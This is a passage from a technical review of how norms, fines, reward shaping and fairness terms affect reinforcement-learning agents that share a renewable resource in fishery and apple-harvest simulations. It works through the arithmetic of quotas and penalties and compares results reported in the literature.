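| 1 | 20,000 | 750 | 20,000 | 522 |
| 5 | 17,830 | 750 | 22,905 | 598 |
| 10 | 13,047 | 750 | 25,468 | 664 |
| 14 | 4,966 | 750 | 26,763 | 698 |
| 15 | 1,572 | 314 on average | 27,005 | 704 |

Under the quota, the agents take 3,750 units in the first round and leave 16,250, which regrow by only 3,291. The stock is then 459 units smaller than at the start, so it grows less in the next round, and the shortfall widens every round. In round 15, two agents take 750 units each, a third agent takes the last 72, and the lake is empty after a total harvest of about 54,100 units.

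Under the share, the agents take 2,609 units in the first round and the stock regrows by 3,403. The stock keeps rising towards 28,750, and by round 30 each agent's catch is within 1 percent of 750. Over 200 rounds the group takes about 739,500 units, almost 14 times as much as under the quota.

No agent ever violated the quota. Over-usage, measured against a limit of 750, would be zero in a run that destroyed the fishery. High compliance is therefore poor evidence that a norm works, unless the norm is right for the stock.

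Dasgupta and colleagues' analysis explains why the quota fails. For any constant total harvest below the maximum sustainable yield, there are two stock levels at which regrowth exactly replaces the harvest. A stock above the lower level settles at the upper one, but one that falls below the lower level keeps falling. As the quota rises towards the maximum sustainable yield, the two levels move closer together until they meet at K/2, which leaves no margin for error. A quota of 750 is sustainable indefinitely only if the starting stock is at least 28,750, as it is for one in sixteen of the starting stocks drawn in Cheang and colleagues' simulation. Some slightly smaller stocks would decline slowly enough to last the 200 rounds.

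A lower quota is safer but wasteful. Starting from 20,000 units, the largest whole-number quota that never exhausts the stock is 666 per agent. For the stock to last even when it starts as low as 10,000, the quota could be at most 402, and the group would harvest 402,000 units in an episode, just over half the benchmark. A regulator that monitors the stock can avoid this loss by raising the limit as the stock recovers, but then the limit is no longer a fixed quota.

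### What a share rule gets wrong

A share rule requires a measurement of the stock and a good estimate of its growth rate, r. *Pretty darn good control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) warns that this kind of rule is particularly sensitive to errors in r. Suppose the designer in the running example believed r was 0.3 when it was really 0.2. The maximum sustainable yield would be 2,500 units a round, but agents taking 2.6 percent each would reduce the stock until together they caught only 1,875 a round. If r were 0.15 or lower, the same share would eventually exhaust the lake.

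The usual protection is to allow less than the calculated share, and Montealegre-Mora and colleagues tested a version that allows 80 percent of it. In the running example, if r is 0.3 as expected, this reduces the group's eventual harvest by only 5 percent, to about 3,560 units a round. If r is 0.2, the group would get about 2,430, which is close to the maximum and much better than the 1,875 from the full share.

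A minimum-stock norm avoids this problem when there is no discounting, because K/2 doesn't depend on r. It also rebuilds a depleted stock as fast as possible. From 20,000 units, it would yield about 741,000 over 200 rounds if agents followed it throughout. That is only about 1,600 more than the share rule yields, and nobody can fish in the first two rounds. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues note that managers seldom use this approach outside salmon fisheries because it requires closures like these.

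The norm also has to divide the surplus. If it only required agents to leave 25,000 units, then at a stock of 28,750 the first two agents could take 1,500 each, the third could take 750, and the last two would get nothing. With a fixed order of turns, these would be the same two agents in every round. Giving each agent a fifth of the surplus prevents this. Under a share rule, the program should calculate every agent's limit from the stock at the start of the round, or agents later in the order will get less.

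Many real fisheries use a rule between these two. In most US fisheries, according to Montealegre-Mora and colleagues, the permitted fishing rate is constant over one range of stock sizes and changes linearly over another. *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024) compares a precautionary rule of this type, defined by two reference stocks and a maximum rate, with a constant rate and with neural-network policies trained by reinforcement learning. In a learning experiment, such a rule could protect a small stock without an abrupt switch between fishing and closure.

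The best form for the norm also depends on which other species live in the lake. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues trained a single reinforcement-learning manager on four simulated fisheries. With one species and random variation, the learned policy matched constant escapement, while a constant share did considerably worse. With three interacting species, two of them harvested, a constant share beat constant escapement, and the learned policy beat both. A norm calculated for one species can therefore lose much of its advantage when that species competes with others or eats them.

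Agents that can't observe the stock can't directly check a share norm or a minimum-stock norm. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) studied such agents in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, where each agent saw only its own past actions and rewards. They also derived the planner's optimum without discounting, in which everyone fishes at maximum effort or not at all. The point at which to switch changes from step to step, and finding it requires knowing the stock and everyone else's strategy.

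A limit on effort would avoid the problem in their fishery, where each agent chooses its effort. Over most of the range of stocks, the same effort catches half as much when the stock is half as large, so limiting an agent's effort would work like a limit on the share of the stock it catches, without anyone measuring the stock. This would not help in the running example, where a small stock is no harder to fish.

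### Apples and territories

In a grid world, the designer can calculate a local version of the optimum. Take an isolated patch of five apple sites, all within two squares of one another. If n apples remain, there are 5 − n empty sites where an apple could grow back, and the chance at each one depends on n. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of new apples per step. The table does this for the regrowth rules of Perolat and colleagues, of SocialJax, and of a similar game in Biancacci (2022), in *Norm Inference in Social Dilemmas*:

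| Apples left | Perolat and colleagues | SocialJax | Biancacci |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first two rules, the patch regrows fastest with three apples left, so three corresponds to K/2 in the lake. A suitable norm would forbid an agent to pick an apple unless at least three others remain within two squares of it. Under Biancacci's rule, leaving one apple is marginally better, but one more pick would leave the patch bare for the rest of the episode, so leaving three still seems wiser.

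An agent can check this norm from what it sees around it, without knowing how many apples are left on the whole map. But two agents picking from the same patch in the same step can each comply and still leave only two apples. In larger or overlapping patches, more sites affect one another, so the best number to leave would be different, and the designer would probably have to find it by simulation.

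Private areas instead limit where an agent may harvest, but not how much. Biancacci tested them with two agents on a map divided by a wall into equal halves. The apples grew in groups of five, and each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps. When both agents could go anywhere, they often stripped the whole map early, although in some episodes they picked badly enough for apples to survive. When each agent had to stay in its own half, both learned after some training to keep harvesting until the end. They picked mainly from two groups and left the farthest one almost untouched for most of the episode, apparently as a reserve from which the others could regrow.

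Biancacci's agents could not leave their own halves, so an agent that spared an apple could still collect it later. This removes the reason Hardin gave for overharvesting. The wall would probably not have been enough without this confinement, since rooms that anyone could enter barely helped the selfish agents in SocialJax.

Private areas do not correct for impatience. Biancacci used a discount factor of 0.999 per step, which makes an apple 100 steps away worth about 0.90 of an apple now. An owner with a discount factor of 0.95 would value the same apple at less than 0.01, and might well strip its own half. Private areas also require a resource that stays in place, as apple trees do. In a lake with a single stock, a fish that one agent spares can swim into another agent's half.

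## Subtracting a penalty for overharvesting from the reward

A limit on catches does nothing unless agents have a reason to keep to it. The most direct way to give them one is to lower the reward whenever the catch exceeds the limit:

reward = c − λv, where v = max(0, c − l)

Here c is the agent's catch, l is the limit, v is the violation and λ is the penalty weight. Up to the limit, the agent's reward equals its catch. Beyond it, each extra unit caught adds 1 to the reward and incurs a penalty of λ, so overfishing lowers the reward if λ is more than 1.

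### One update with the penalty

Suppose an agent in the running example takes 1,500 units when the limit is 750, and the penalty weight is 1.5. The learning rate α is 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The agent's current estimate of the value of taking 1,500 units at this stock is 5,000, and its highest estimate for any action in the next state is 4,000.

Without a norm, this turn's calculated value is 1,500 + 0.99 × 4,000 = 5,460. This is higher than the old estimate of 5,000, so the estimate rises to 5,046. With the norm, a penalty of 1,125 for the violation of 750 reduces the reward to 375. The calculated value is then 375 + 0.99 × 4,000 = 4,335, and the estimate falls from 5,000 to 4,933.5.

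If the agent had taken 750 instead, the calculated value would have been 750 + 3,960 = 4,710 with or without the norm. (This ignores the small benefit of leaving 750 more fish in the lake.) Without the penalty, overfishing is worth more than complying, at 5,460 compared with 4,710. The penalty lowers the value of overfishing to 4,335, so an agent that tries both actions often enough will learn to comply.

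### Fines and internal penalties

The penalty can take fish away from the agent, or it can leave the catch alone and change only the reward the agent learns from. Cheang and colleagues subtract a fine from the violator's catch in the same turn. The fine does not put fish back in the lake, because the program has already removed the whole catch from the stock. When members are fined, the group therefore has two totals, the harvest it took and the smaller net harvest it kept.

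With an internal penalty, the agent in the example keeps all 1,500 fish, and the reward of 375 exists only inside the training program. A model can learn such a penalty from data, so the designer does not have to write it by hand. Caftory and colleagues trained a model to predict rewards, and it learned to give agents a smaller reward for eating an apple when few other apples were nearby.

A fine and an internal penalty of the same size lead to the same learning update, since both produce a reward of 375. But a fine can also influence agents that somebody else built, as long as they respond to how much they keep. Cheang and colleagues had such agents in mind, and give the example of self-driving cars. Carmakers compete on speed and may have little incentive to design considerate vehicles, and the cars could not safely punish one another on the road. An internal penalty requires control over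 how each agent learns, but it takes no fish from the group.

An internal penalty can also be larger than the catch. With a weight of 4, taking 1,500 units against a limit of 750 brings a penalty of 3,000, so the reward is −1,500. A program can handle a negative reward, but a real fisher would have to pay the difference from savings.

### How heavy the penalty must be

Cheang and colleagues set the fine at (c − l)(m + 1), where m is a fine multiplier. (They write the multiplier as λ, but the penalty weight as defined above is m + 1.) An agent that exceeds the limit keeps

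c − (c − l)(m + 1) = l − m(c − l)

With a limit l of 750 and a catch c of 1,500, the agent keeps 375 if m is 0.5, keeps nothing if m is 1, and loses 1,500 if m is 3. If m is 0, it keeps 750, the same as if it had complied. The fine then only confiscates the excess, so the agent gains nothing by complying, even though it takes twice as many fish from the lake when it violates the limit.

This assumes that the regulator catches every violation. If it catches each one with probability p, the agent's expected gain from violating instead of complying is

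(c − l)[1 − p(m + 1)]

An agent that considers only the current turn therefore complies only if p(m + 1) exceeds 1. The regulator has to catch more than two-thirds of violations when the penalty weight m is 0.5, and more than a quarter when m is 3, the highest value Cheang and colleagues allowed. With the one-in-sixteen chance of inspection in the Colombian villages, m would have to exceed 15.

An agent that considers the future needs less deterrence, because overfishing also reduces its own later catches. If a fish left in the lake adds d fish to the agent's discounted future catch, the condition becomes p(m + 1) > 1 − d. In the earlier example with ten agents, d was about 0.18, so a penalty of just over 0.82 was enough. But d depends on the other agents, and falls to about zero if they catch whatever one agent spares. Keeping p(m + 1) above 1 is safer, because it makes compliance worthwhile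 whatever the others do.

A fine that doesn't grow with the violation has a different threshold. If a regulator catches every violation and charges a flat 500 units, an agent with a limit of 750 will not take 1,000, because it would gain only 250, but it will take 1,500, because it would gain 750. *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* (2026) finds a similar threshold in a population that can cooperate or defect while resources are abundant. If the fine is smaller than the extra payoff from defecting against a cooperator, one stable outcome is that everyone defects and the resource is depleted. In the paper's numerical examples of weak fines, this was the only stable outcome.

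A strong penalty for harvesting above a threshold brings agents down to that limit but gives them no reason to harvest less, so a heavier penalty cannot make up for a limit that is too high. *Non-exchangeable evolutionary and mean field games and their applications* (2025) models a population whose members choose how intensively to harvest and are penalized once they reach a set intensity. A small penalty barely changed their choices, while a large enough one led them to harvest at close to that intensity.

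Learning agents also exceed the limit by accident. While a policy-gradient agent explores, its catches scatter around a target. Raising the target by one unit adds a unit to every catch, but it also adds λ units to the penalty whenever the catch is over the limit. If the agent considers only the current turn and the regulator detects every violation, its best target is the one at which it exceeds the limit with probability 1/λ. This means exceeding the limit two-thirds of the time when m is 0.5, half the time when m is 1, and a quarter of the time when m is 3. A penalty just above the threshold would therefore make a perfectly precise agent comply, but an imprecise one would still violate the norm on most turns.

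Very heavy penalties also have a drawback, because an agent might learn to stop fishing before it discovers that a catch at the limit earns a good reward. Suppose the limit is 375 and an untrained agent picks catches at random between 0 and 1,500. It loses about 94 units a turn on average if m is 1, and about 938 if m is 3, so it would do better not to fish at all. The designer can start with a lighter penalty and raise it later, or use a technique from constrained learning that adjusts the weight automatically in response to violations.

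### Why potential-based shaping cannot remove the dilemma

Programmers often add terms to a reward to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. They usually want the agent to learn the same behaviour faster, and in 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of added reward guarantees this for a single agent. It is known as potential-based shaping:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

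The potential Φ can be any function of the state, as long as it is zero when the episode ends. In a fishery, the designer might let Φ increase with the stock, so that agents earn a bonus when the stock grows and lose it when the stock shrinks. These bonuses and losses cancel out over the episode, so they don't work as a norm against overharvesting, even though they look like one.

To see why, suppose γ is 1, Φ is a tenth of the stock, and the lake starts with 20,000 fish. The potential starts at 2,000 and must end at zero, so each agent's added rewards sum to −2,000. If the agents empty the lake in four rounds, they lose the 2,000 along the way. If they conserve the fish for 200 rounds, they may receive bonuses, but the last step subtracts all the remaining potential. When γ is below 1, the discounted sum is still −Φ(s₀) for every strategy, where s₀ is the starting state. Dropping the condition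 that Φ ends at zero would change the incentives, because it would amount to rewarding agents for the fish left at the end.

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extends the result to Markov games in which each agent has its own reward. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Lu and colleagues prove that a game has the same Nash equilibria with and without potential-based shaping. So if it was an equilibrium for every agent to overharvest before shaping, it still is, and shaping cannot create an equilibrium in which agents restrain their harvesting.

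They also prove that any added reward that depends only on the old and new states but does not have this form changes the equilibria in some games. The overharvesting penalty depends on the agent's own catch, and no later bonus cancels it, so it can change which behaviour earns the most reward, but only if it is large enough.

Shaping can still affect how agents learn. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) cites a finding by Eric Wiewiora that shaping is equivalent to starting the agent with different initial values, such as higher estimates for a full lake. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the potential can even change during training without altering the equilibria, but the theorem does not show whether this helps or hinders learning in a limited time. Where restraint and overharvesting are both equilibria, as they may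 be for two patient agents in a fishery where fish stocks regrow quickly, shaping could influence which one the agents reach, but it cannot help if overharvesting is the only equilibrium.

Some methods keep an added reward from changing which behavior is best in the original task, but a norm against overharvesting needs to change it. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes one method that converts the added reward into potential-based form and another that gradually reduces its weight to zero during training. Converting an overharvesting penalty would cancel its effect on the agents' incentives, and phasing it out would leave them learning from their catch alone by the end.

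### A regulator that learns the limit and the fine

Cheang and colleagues trained a regulator to choose the limit and the fine, so the designer doesn't have to set them. They later called this setup a norm-enhanced Markov game. It is an ordinary Markov game with a set of possible norms and a regulator that changes the norm at fixed intervals. The current norm is part of the state, so the players can observe it. The regulator has its own observations, actions, reward and discount factor, and the formal definition doesn't depend on how the players work internally.

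At the start of each period, the regulator observes the stock and how regrowth has compared with the harvest, both recently and over a longer span, and adjusts the limit and the fine multiplier. The players then take turns fishing. After each turn, the program subtracts any fine from the player's reward, and the player updates its policy. At the end of the period, the regulator receives a reward proportional to the players' combined catch and updates its policy. Cheang and colleagues trained the regulator with soft actor-critic, a standard method that learns from stored experience.

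In their 2022 experiment, the players at first learned to take as much as possible, as fast as possible. Around episode 500, the regulator learned to raise the total harvest by lowering the limit so that the stock could regrow. The limit then moved towards 750 units per player, and by the end the harvest was "relatively close" to the 750,000 benchmark.

Cheang (2023), in *A Centralized Norm Synthesis and Norm Enforcement Framework*, a master's thesis, repeated the comparison with ten runs of each case and gave exact figures. Here the regulator changed the norm every 100 turns and caught every violation. Average harvests after 5,000 training episodes were:

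| Case | Total harvest | Share of benchmark | Harvest after fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 21,252 | 3% | 21,252 |
| Regulator | 512,459 | 68% | 453,683 |
| Benchmark | 750,000 | 100% | 750,000 |

Without a regulator, the agents took barely more than the 20,000 units that the lake held on average at the start, so regrowth added almost nothing to the harvest. With a regulator, they took about 24 times as much. They lost 11 percent of that harvest to fines but still kept far more than unregulated agents caught.

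They also fell almost a third short of the benchmark, and the results varied widely, with a reported spread of about 152,000 units either side of the average. If every agent had obeyed the share rule of 2.6 percent, the group would have taken about 739,500 units from a starting stock of 20,000. Trained agents would probably not obey it perfectly. But Cheang did not test the same fine with a limit calculated in advance, so the experiment doesn't show whether the regulator needed to learn the limit.

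In the thesis, unlike in the 2022 experiment, the players first learned to avoid fishing because they were fined so often. The limit started at about 375 and the multiplier at about 1, values at which an agent fishing at random would lose about 94 units a turn. The players then gradually raised their catches. After about episode 1,000, their catches were around 100 units away from the limit on average, but the excesses and shortfalls cancelled out.

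Cheang expected players to stay just below the limit. He suggests that inaccuracy and unstable training kept them from doing so, but the fine itself may also have contributed. With a multiplier near 1, an imprecise agent does best if it exceeds the limit about half the time. The regulator learned to lower the limit when fish were scarce and raise it when they were plentiful.

### Harsher fines

Cheang, José and Sichman, in *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, tested whether heavier fines improve the outcome. They fixed the multiplier at one of four values and left the regulator to set only the limit. The thesis reports the same experiment with exact figures:

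| Fine multiplier | Total harvest | Harvest after fines | Units caught above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 324,032 | 229,781 | 62,800 |
| 1 | 414,934 | 370,120 | 22,400 |
| 2 | 507,438 | 463,129 | 14,800 |
| 3 | 531,076 | 524,033 | 1,800 |

The last column comes from dividing the fines by m + 1. (The thesis labels the final net figure 0.5, but it evidently belongs to a multiplier of 3.)

All four multipliers are above the threshold for a short-sighted agent when the regulator catches every violation, but their results differ greatly. Agents lost 29 percent of their harvest to fines at a multiplier of 0.5, but only about 1 percent at a multiplier of 3, because they rarely exceeded the limit by much. Heavier fines took less from the group in total and protected the stock better. Cheang and colleagues suggest that stronger penalties give players a clearer learning signal. The calculation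 for imprecise agents also predicts fewer violations as the multiplier rises.

The evidence for the individual steps is weaker than the table suggests. At multipliers of 0.5 and 1, the reported spread was at least about 250,000 units on either side of the average. With ten runs per multiplier, the difference in total harvest between 0.5 and 3 is probably real, but the difference between 1 and 3 could be due to chance. Cheang, José and Sichman did not test multipliers above 3, so the experiment cannot show at what multiplier fines begin to discourage fishing altogether.

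When the regulator could choose the multiplier, the group took 512,459 units, about the same as with a fixed multiplier of 2 and slightly less than with 3, so letting it choose brought no clear benefit. In this simulation, a designer could fix a high multiplier and have the regulator learn only the limit.

The experiments also leave out imperfect detection, which Cheang planned to study later. If the regulator caught only a quarter of violations, even a multiplier of 3 would leave a short-sighted agent indifferent between complying and overfishing, so the good result at 3 depends on reliable monitoring as well as a heavy fine.

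### More frequent updates

A second experiment varied how often the regulator could change the norm. The regulator again set both the limit and the fine:

| Turns between updates | Decisions in a full episode | Total harvest | Share of benchmark | Harvest after fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 609,520 | 81% | 537,525 |
| 100 | 10 | 512,459 | 68% | 453,683 |
| 200 | 5 | 378,015 | 50% | 311,340 |
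| 500 | 2 | 271,586 | 36% | 259,227 |

An earlier example helps explain the pattern. With a starting stock of 20,000 and a limit of 750 units per agent, the lake is empty within 15 rounds, or 75 turns, so a regulator that acts every 100 turns is too late to correct the limit. One that acts every 50 turns can respond after ten rounds, when about 11,600 units remain. It could then lower the limit by 400, the largest change the simulation allows, and the stock would begin to recover if the agents complied.

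Slow updates also harm learning. After the stock runs out, the players keep taking turns until the period ends, but they learn nothing from these turns because no action earns a reward. The regulator also has fewer decisions to learn from. It makes at most 10,000 decisions in 5,000 episodes if it acts every 500 turns, compared with up to 80,000 in 4,000 episodes if it acts every 50. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of faster control from that of more training. Giving each regulator the same number of decisions would help distinguish the two.

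The result for updates every 50 turns also depends on when training stops. The figure in the table comes from episode 4,000, after which the harvest dropped by about 33 percent. That would bring it to roughly 408,000 units, below the 512,459 for updates every 100 turns. Cheang, José and Sichman attribute the drop to unstable training but did not test this. Their evidence supports updating more often than every 200 or 500 turns, but it does not show that 50 is better than 100.

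### A fish pond with a sustainability penalty

A different simulation compares a penalty with a reward that makes agents take the group into account. *An Agent-based Model of the Tragedy of the Commons* (2026), from the online simulation library CoMSES Net, describes a few fishermen who learn how much to catch from a shared stock. Each has a different "greed factor", which affects how intensively he fishes. The designer can reward the fishermen for profit alone, add a penalty for unsustainable harvesting, give them different preferences, or add a cooperation mechanism.

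CoMSES Net's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Modeling, Validation and Policy Simulation* reports that fishermen who learned only from profit quickly depleted the pond. The sustainability penalty considerably reduced harvesting and kept the stock low but sustainable. The stock recovered most under cooperation, which built limits on the group's harvest into each fisherman's own payoff.

The summary includes no harvest totals and no comparison with a socially optimal policy. This matters because a sustainable stock can still produce far less than it could. In the running example, a lake with 5,000 units left after fishing adds only 1,350 a round, compared with 3,750 at the most productive stock level. The low stock under the penalty may mean that the penalty was too weak or the limit too generous, so the better result with cooperation doesn't show that a well-chosen penalty would do worse.

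### When the regulator sets a bad norm

A regulator that controls limits and fines can also do harm. Cheang and colleagues themselves warn that a badly designed regulator could lead the group to a bad outcome and that its designer may not have good intentions. A decentralised group has some protection against this because no single agent's error changes the rule for everyone.

Honest mistakes can be enough to collapse the stock. In one late episode from the thesis, the stock was healthy for the first 300 turns while the regulator kept raising the limit. The players then exceeded a limit that was already too high, and the stock collapsed before the regulator could lower the limit. A designer could guard against this by capping the limit at a share of the stock, but would need a reasonable estimate of how fast the stock regrows to set the cap.

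In the formal definition of the norm-enhanced Markov game, the regulator earns the sum of the players' rewards, which fines reduce, but in the description of the experiment, it earns a reward proportional to their total catch. With the second reward, fines don't reduce what the regulator earns, so it has no direct incentive to avoid the waste that Ostrom's subjects caused by fining one another too often. Rewarding it for the harvest minus fines would correct this, although its reward still might not depend on how unequally the players share that harvest.

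Redistributing the fines can also distort the norm. In a simulation by the economists Zosh et al., policy makers who could redistribute fines ended up imposing draconian sanctions, possibly because redistribution makes a large fine less costly for the group as a whole. Calculating the policy in advance avoids some of these dangers, but Zosh et al. also found that a policy calculated for perfectly rational agents could forgo substantial gains in welfare, so agents that learn imperfectly may need a different norm. When the agents in the simulation voted for representatives who set the policy, they solved the commons problem fairly well.

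Adding a norm can leave the group worse off. *Triggering the tragedy* simulated fishers with different goals and found that those who were easily satisfied avoided overharvesting without any management, but imposing quotas on them triggered the tragedy of the commons. This is unlikely with agents that earn more for every extra fish, because they are never satisfied. The risk is greater for agents whose reward levels off once they have caught enough. A designer can check for it by training the same agents without the norm.

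## Penalising unfair outcomes instead of excess harvest

Penalising agents for exceeding a harvest limit works well only if the limit is a good one, and a designer who doesn't know how fast the stock regrows can't calculate a good limit. The designer can instead penalise agents when some end up with much more than others, which requires knowing only what each agent has collected. An agent that overharvests will often collect more than agents that hold back, so inequality can be a sign of overharvesting, except when every agent overharvests at the same rate.

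### Envy and guilt in the reward

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that many people dislike unequal outcomes, both when they have less than others and when they have more. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned this model into a reward for learning agents, and later studies of fairness in harvesting games often use it as their starting point. Agent i learns from

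uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, N is the number of agents, and the sums run over all the other agents. The weight α (no longer the learning rate) sets how much an agent loses for having less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy. The weight β sets how much it loses for having more, which they compare to guilt.

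The quantity e is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older rewards count for less. On each step, the program multiplies the total by a constant κ below 1 and adds the new reward. The program compares these totals instead of single rewards because agents rarely pick apples at the same moment. If it compared single rewards, an agent would look rich on one step and equal to the others on the next.

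Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose three agents have running totals of 6, 3 and 0, and nobody picks an apple on this step:

| Agent | Running total | Envy penalty | Guilt penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0.05/2 × (3 + 6) = 0.225 |
| B | 3 | 5/2 × 3 = 7.5 | 0.05/2 × 3 = 0.075 |
| C | 0 | 5/2 × (6 + 3) = 22.5 | 0 |

The guilt penalty is small on each step, but A incurs it on every step until its running total fades. If κ is 0.95, the discount factor is 0.99 and A stays ahead of the others, the guilt from one more apple eventually adds up to about 0.84 of an apple, which removes most of the incentive to pick it.

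C can reduce its envy by picking apples or by firing a beam, which lowers C's reward by 1 and the reward of the agent it hits by 50. Picking an apple would change C's reward on this step from −22.5 to −16.5. Firing at A would change it to about −12.1 (ignoring any fading), because C would then envy only B. C therefore does better by firing, whether A got ahead by stripping a sparse patch or by finding a dense one.

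### Why envy worked better than guilt

Hughes and colleagues tested the reward in Harvest, a version of the apple game with five agents and episodes of 1,000 steps. A fining beam replaces the time-out beam used by Perolat and colleagues, so an agent hit by it stays on the map and can keep harvesting. The agents learned with A3C, a policy-gradient method closely related to A2C.

When all five agents had the guilt term, the group earned a slightly higher return than a group of selfish agents, ate somewhat more apples, and spread its harvest a little more evenly over the episode. Envy improved all of these measures much more, even when only one of the five agents had it.

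Guilt makes it less attractive for an agent to take more than the others. Hughes and colleagues suggest that this helped little in Harvest because the signal was noisy. Who is ahead depends on the arrangement of the apples, which changes quickly. The guilt penalty is also the same for picking an apple from a full patch, which does no harm, as for picking the last apple in a patch. Agents with the guilt term are easy to exploit, so it works only if most of the group has it. Guilt worked much better in Cleanup, a game where apples grow only if agents clean a river, because cleaning quickly produces apples for the others and so reduces the guilt.

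Envy works through punishment. An envious agent fines whoever is ahead, and the others learn to avoid behaviour that gets them fined. Learning from the depletion itself would be much harder, because the harm comes long after the harvest that caused it. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy signal, effective policing did not develop, which supports this explanation.

The envy result therefore depends on the beam, because without it C could reduce its envy only by picking more apples, not by showing restraint. The result also depends on overharvesters being visibly ahead when they do the damage. Scarcity probably helps, because an agent that finds one of the last apples pulls ahead of agents that find none, and taking that apple harms regrowth the most.

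The fines used up a lot of reward, as they did for Ostrom's laboratory subjects. Each hit took the equivalent of 51 apples from the group, and Hughes and colleagues describe the resulting cooperation as grossly inefficient.

### Later tests of inequity aversion

The envy result has not held up well in a different setup. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) tested the same reward on seven agents that learned with PPO and could see the whole map. The group's return averaged −1,935 per episode, about what it would lose from 38 hits if it picked no apples. The agents either harvested almost nothing or fired at one another.

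The three-agent example suggests how such a fight could start. Once C has fined A, A is 47 behind B and 43 behind C, so its envy penalty rises to 225. A could cut that penalty to about 120 by fining C in return. Mohamed and colleagues used a larger group, a different learning method and a wider view than Hughes and colleagues, so their result does not show that the original one was wrong. But they tuned the weights before the final eight runs, so poorly chosen weights are unlikely to explain the failure.

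Agents did better when they valued the others' outcomes instead of comparing them with their own. In one version, each agent learned to predict its own reward and used that prediction to judge how well the others were doing. These agents earned twice the return of plain PPO agents and ate their apples four times later on average. Mohamed and colleagues explain that when an agent stripped a patch, it judged the others' prospects to be worse, which reduced the credit that action received. Agents that saw the others' actual rewards produced even more, but one agent got almost all the extra apples.

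Comparing rewards can also mislead agents when the same behaviour earns them different rewards. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) trained ten DQN agents in a harvest game where five earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners incurred such large penalties that they stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples.

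Demir and colleagues corrected this by measuring each agent against its own past:

ê = (e − e_min)/(e_max − e_min)

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest running totals that the agent has had so far. Two agents that are each two-thirds of the way up their own ranges then count as equal, whatever an apple is worth to each. Agents also compared themselves using what they could see and what nearby agents passed on, instead of having access to all the rewards. With these changes, both types of agent harvested actively and used the beam less. The correction makes the comparison between agents fairer, but the comparison still doesn't depend on the stock. If all the agents are near the top of their ranges while they strip the map, their penalties for envy and guilt are small.

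### How equal shares can ruin a stock

If the lake from the running example starts at 28,750 units, five agents can take 750 each per round indefinitely. If they take 1,500 each instead, they empty it in the sixth round. The envy and guilt penalties are zero in both cases as long as the agents' catches are equal, so the agents earn twice as much in the first rounds by overharvesting.

Now suppose that every agent takes the same amount h and one of them considers a change. To keep the arithmetic simple, compare only the catches in a single round. If the agent takes x more than the others, it gains x and loses βx to guilt. If it takes x less, it gives up x and loses another αx to envy. Two things follow:

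- If β is below 1, each agent gains by taking more than the others, so they all end up taking the maximum.
- If β is above 1, no agent gains by changing its catch, whatever h is. The group can be stuck at 1,500 each just as easily as it can settle at 750.

Keeping running totals over several rounds would lower the threshold for β, and the agents' concern for their own future catches would encourage some restraint. But the penalties themselves do not favour 750 over 1,500. They can help a group keep to a sustainable harvest once it has found one, and they can also penalise the first agent to try it. With α = 5, an agent that takes 750 while the other four take 1,500 each gets a reward of 750 − 3,750 = −3,000.

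Trained agents can also be almost perfectly equal and still deplete their resource. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* reports the following results for two agents in Harvest:

| What the agents learned from | Group reward per step | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Average reward of the group | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.43 | 0.93 |
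| Altruism and fairness combined | 0.72 | 0.96 |

The selfish agents shared the apples most equally, yet hardly any apples remained at the end of the episode. The inequity-averse agents also depleted the apples. These figures come from a single random seed, so the small differences mean little, but they show that agents can overharvest even when equality is near 1.

The combined method did best because it depends on how much the agents get as well as how evenly they share it. It replaces the agent's expected future reward R with

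(w₁R₁^ρ + w₂R₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weights w set how much the agent cares about itself and the other agent, and a lower ρ increases the penalty for inequality. With equal weights and ρ = 0.5, rewards of 8 and 0 score the same as rewards of 2 and 2, and half as much as rewards of 4 and 4. Equal rewards from a depleted fishery therefore score lower than equal rewards from a productive one.

Most of the benefit in Harvest seems to have come from altruism. Putting less weight on the agent's own reward eliminated the late decline in returns. With five agents, changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference, and even ρ = −10 only reduced the decline.

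Group size can also determine whether agents overharvest, even if they all have the same incentives. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), groups of two to four learners kept an apple game productive in all five runs, but groups of five to seven stripped the map of apples. An agent in a larger group bears a smaller share of the future loss, and a penalty on inequality does not offset that.

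### Rewarding agents for helping the worst-off

Another way to build fairness into the reward is to consider only the agent that has the least. The philosopher John Rawls argued that a society with unequal shares should give priority to its worst-off members. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) applies this principle, known as maximin, to DQN agents called RAWL·E.

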